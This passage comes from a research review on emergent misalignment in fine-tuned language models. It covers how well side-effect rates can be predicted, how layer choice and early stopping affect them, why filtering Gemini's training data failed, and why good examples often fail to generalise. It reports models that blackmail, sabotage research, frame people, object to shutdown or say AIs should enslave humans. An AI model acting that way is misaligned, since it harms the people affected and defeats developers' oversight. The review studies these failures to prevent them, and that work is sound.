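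The predictions were typically off by about ten percentage points for both traits. R² compares the errors with the spread in the rates, so the lower R² for unsafe advice may partly reflect a smaller spread. With errors of this size, a developer can predict whether a side effect will be rare or common, but not whether its rate will be 2% or 8%.

The high R² values are less impressive than they look, because the learning rates ranged over six orders of magnitude. Some models had learned almost nothing and others had learned the trait thoroughly, and almost any two effects of training would be strongly correlated over such a range. The fact that different models fall on the same line is more informative, because the range of learning rates doesn't guarantee that.

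The rates also depend heavily on how the answers are judged. When Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, their own judge rated 25.4% of them unsafe, but only 4.3% counted as misaligned under the scoring rules from the insecure-code study. A straight line fitted both sets of scores well. Most of what spread in these experiments seems to have been careless advice rather than hostility.

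This method can't predict a side effect from the training data alone. A developer has to train the model, measure the trait in the subject it was trained on, and already have a line relating that subject to the other one for the same trait. The developer could use the line to estimate how much training on bad medical advice will worsen a model's advice about home repairs, but couldn't have used it to foresee that a model trained on insecure code might say that AIs should enslave humans.

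### Training settings that change the spread

To teach a model a task without the side effect, developers need a setting that changes the line rather than just moving the model along it. Most of the settings Mukherjee and colleagues tried didn't do this. Lower learning rates and shorter training reduced the side effect mainly because the model learned less. In the larger Qwen model, changing either the LoRA rank or the weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, changed the slope by at most 0.13.

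The result for weight decay is weak evidence because the settings were mild. Over a standard run of 128 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, even the strongest weight decay tested would shrink the weights by only about 0.1%. Weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values, so it doesn't directly penalise large changes.

Training only some of the layers had a clearer effect. The slope for home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers on bad medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For unsafe advice, training the last layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of the 50 comparisons within a single model.

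A lower slope helps mainly when the model has learned the trait well. In the invented example, halving the slope to 0.3 cuts the predicted rate for home repairs from 49% to 34% if the rate for medicine is 90%. If the rate for medicine is 50%, its probit is zero, so the prediction is 21% with either slope. The same pattern appears in the real data. The researchers compared models that had nearly the same rate in the trained subject but had been trained in different layers. Training the last layers reduced unsafe advice on other subjects by a median of 2 percentage points overall, but by 28 points where the rate in the trained subject was at least 50%.

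It isn't clear why the choice of layers matters. Steering produces the most unsafe advice when applied to the middle layers, so the trait isn't simply stored in the early layers. The choice of layers made no difference for sycophancy, which was about as common in subjects the model wasn't trained on as in the one it was. But the larger Qwen model showed a similar effect of depth on a reading test, which the researchers scored against reference answers instead of using a judge model, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on harmful content or on anything like a persona.

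*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also tried to separate the task from the side effect, using 29 learning schedules. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for runs with both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another run. On 24 questions about harmful subjects, the largest such gap in alignment scores was 14 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the type of score. On all 320 questions from the same set, the gap was about 2 points, so most of the apparent improvement was noise. Training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84 across the runs, so models that learned the bad advice better also tended to be more misaligned elsewhere.

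That search may have been too narrow to find a better solution. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had almost identical loss curves, so they may all have led to nearly the same solution.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) are more optimistic in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They found that misalignment appears late in training, when the model has almost finished learning the task, so a developer can often avoid it by stopping early. This is compatible with the finding that shorter training only moves a model along the line without changing the line itself. In the invented example, raising the rate for medicine from 90% to 99% looks like a small improvement on the task, but it raises the predicted rate for home repairs from 49% to 72%. Stopping early can therefore remove much of the side effect with little loss of performance on the task.

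How well early stopping works depends on the data. In medical training, it avoided one side effect, untruthfulness, in 67% of cases, and misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the subjects were closer in meaning. Betley's models trained on insecure code diverged from those trained on secure code before either group had finished learning. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment across random seeds in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and misalignment after medical training, so size may be a useful warning sign before training begins.

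### Traits that survived filtering in Gemini

Researchers deliberately made the training data harmful in all these experiments, but an unwanted trait in a commercial model may come from ordinary training data. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reported that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from reinforcement learning. The next post in the series, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, reported in June 2026 that removing the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly.

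The team studied three of Gemini's traits: it expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it's wrong, it sometimes denies that the year is 2026, and it blackmails someone in a contrived test. To find where these traits came from, they took the pre-trained model behind Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model that doesn't show the traits. They kept the prompts the same and varied which model had written the answers.

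The new model blackmailed and doubted the date when it was trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did neither when it was trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. Answers written by Kimi and GLM, two more outside models, gave a similar result. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, but it hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

The researchers then changed only the answers to prompts that seemed relevant. For doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 where an answer involved role-play.

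| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by Gemini | Olmo's original answers | Present |
| Olmo's original answers | Answers by Gemini | Absent |
| Left out | Answers by Gemini | Almost unchanged |

The bottom two rows show why filtering fails. Replacing the answers gives the model examples of how to treat dates properly. Filtering leaves the prompts out, so the model has no such examples and relies on the rest of Gemini's answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether those answers contain mild forms of the trait that a filter misses or suggest a character that would also doubt the date.

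The post treats the results as mild evidence for the persona view, because doubts about the date increased smoothly as more of Gemini's answers were added at random. However, if the model had picked up a single Gemini character, it should have picked up all three traits together, and negative emotion behaved differently from the other two. The post also argues against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. This difference rules out the original form of subliminal learning, but not the hidden effects in preference data that pass between unrelated models.

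The researchers had mixed success at guessing which data mattered. Of the five groups of prompts they tried, only the prompts about dates had an unusual effect on doubts about the date, as one would expect. But almost every group affected blackmail, including 89 prompts that Gemini had refused to answer. Those prompts made up less than 1% of the data, and it isn't obvious why Gemini's refusals should make another model more likely to blackmail someone.

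### Why good behaviour often fails to spread

Developers have found it harder to make a model broadly good with good examples than to make it broadly bad with a few thousand bad ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

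In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it acts as an agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios were almost the same as the test.

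The researchers then generated new answers with an instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, which they removed before training. The assistant acted just as well as before, but its answers now explained why it acted that way. Training on these answers worked much better. In a third dataset, the assistant advised users who faced a dilemma rather than facing one itself.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
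|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Good actions with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with answers revised to fit Claude's constitution | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without that revision | – | 19% |

The constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The last two rows suggest that the quality of the answers mattered more than how closely the prompts resembled the test. Training on the advice data also improved the model's results in a broader automated audit, but training on dilemmas similar to the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

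One possible reason is that a good action is weak evidence of the character behind it. A principled assistant would not blackmail someone, but neither would one that fears being caught or overlooks the opportunity. In Bayesian terms, the example has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong is more likely to come from the principled assistant, so it should shift the odds further. Bad examples, such as insecure programs, are usually more informative than good ones.

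Good examples may also often fail to spread because, under the gradient rule, they hardly change the model. The original Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so the gap for more examples of the same kind is only about 0.22, compared with 0.95 in the earlier example of insecure code. The revised answers were less like what the model would have written unaided, so each should have had a larger effect.

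One of the study's observations is consistent with both reasons. Training the model on highly ethical answers reduced misbehaviour more when the model was first instructed to be ruthless than when it was given no such instruction. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, since an ethical answer is more surprising, and better evidence of a good character, when the model has been told to be ruthless.

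Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the safety training. At the time, this training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so a model acting as an agent may have fallen back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about hostile AIs. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, which suggests the good behaviour was partly tied to the name. If this explanation is right, training on stories about well-behaved AIs should help even if the stories contain no blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

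Training a model to behave well in some conversations can also improve its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model was compared with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. It did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 evaluations and got significantly worse on three. When the new conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on code.

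These conversations were deliberately difficult. They involved conflicting interests or uncertain facts, so a model couldn't do well just by being polite or refusing, and each had its own marking criteria. They may therefore have worked for the same reason as Anthropic's explained answers, but the two studies used different models and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A single trait of "goodness" probably doesn't explain the result. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of about 0.11. That is more than chance, but a model that does well on one evaluation is only slightly more likely to do well on another.

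Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the new model's alignment scores fell less than the comparison model's after further training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The forum post *Context Awareness* reports similar protection from training models to have a particular character. In a Qwen model, all 11 characters reduced later misalignment, even the humorous, poetic and mathematical ones. Most also did so in a Llama model. Any well-established character may be hard to displace, whether or not it is especially good. A useful control would be the same amount of extra training on ordinary answers with no consistent character.

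The effects of training on good examples seem to spread most easily when the examples restore behavior the model recently had. OpenAI could reverse emergent misalignment with a small amount of further fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to the harmful examples. Presumably the model's original behavior was still easy to recover, whereas Anthropic was trying to teach Claude something it had never fully learned.

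### What each view predicted

Many results fit several explanations after the fact, so successful predictions should count for more. Domingues and colleagues point out that differences between models and training methods make it hard to test the explanations against each other. The table therefore gives only a rough score. It counts a result as a prediction if researchers could have derived it from the explanation beforehand and the explanation would have had trouble accounting for the opposite result.

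| View | Best prediction | Explained only afterwards | Awkward result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New character | Stories about good AIs reduce blackmail | Insecure code leads to hostile answers | Gemini's traits had different causes |
| Broad changes are easier | Narrow models become broad once the penalty is gone | Insecure code leads to hostile answers | Good behaviour often stays narrow |
| Spread to similar prompts | Answers to prompts closest to the training data change most | What the changed answers say | A little advice data did as much as far more data resembling the test |
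| Damage | New training weakens earlier safety training | Misaligned answers resemble the pre-trained model's | Claude's improvement lasted through later training |
| Word association | Telling a model it loves 087 makes "owl" more likely | Claims of consciousness lead to objections to shutdown | Advice given in conversations changed what an agent did |

The persona view has done best at predicting the direction of a change. The forum post *Emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* argued that the intent behind training answers affects how they generalise, and that developers could use this to spread traits such as honesty. OpenAI's result and Del Pinal's work on ethical outlooks both fit that proposal. But the persona view rarely predicts how strong an effect will be.

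The similarity view has produced the most precise predictions, because researchers can measure the distance between prompts before training. Anthropic's advice data may be a less serious problem for this view than it seems, because the full gradient rule also depends on the answers, and the answers in the advice data were much better than those in the first set of dilemmas. But to turn this explanation into a prediction, someone would have to calculate the gradients before training and show that they pointed towards better behaviour in the test.

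The view that broad changes are easier to learn does not readily explain why good behaviour can fail to spread. If training generally produces the broader solution, learning to refuse blackmail in thousands of scenarios should have made Claude better in general. A defender could reply that Claude needed only a small correction to handle those scenarios, so the narrow solution was easier in that case. That is plausible, but to turn it into a prediction, researchers would need to measure which solution is easier before they know which one the model learns.

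The damage view predicts that fine-tuning will weaken something, and the word-association view has correctly predicted a few results involving numbers and animals. Neither gave any reason to expect that training a model to advise users on ethical problems would change how it acts when it faces one itself.

None of the five explanations predicted the size of a side effect. The best tool for predicting it is still the line between trained and untrained subjects, a regularity in the measurements that doesn't depend on any of the explanations. Wang and colleagues can also use their "toxic persona" feature to predict whether a model will give misaligned answers, but only by examining its activations after fine-tuning. This could warn a developer before release, but not before training.
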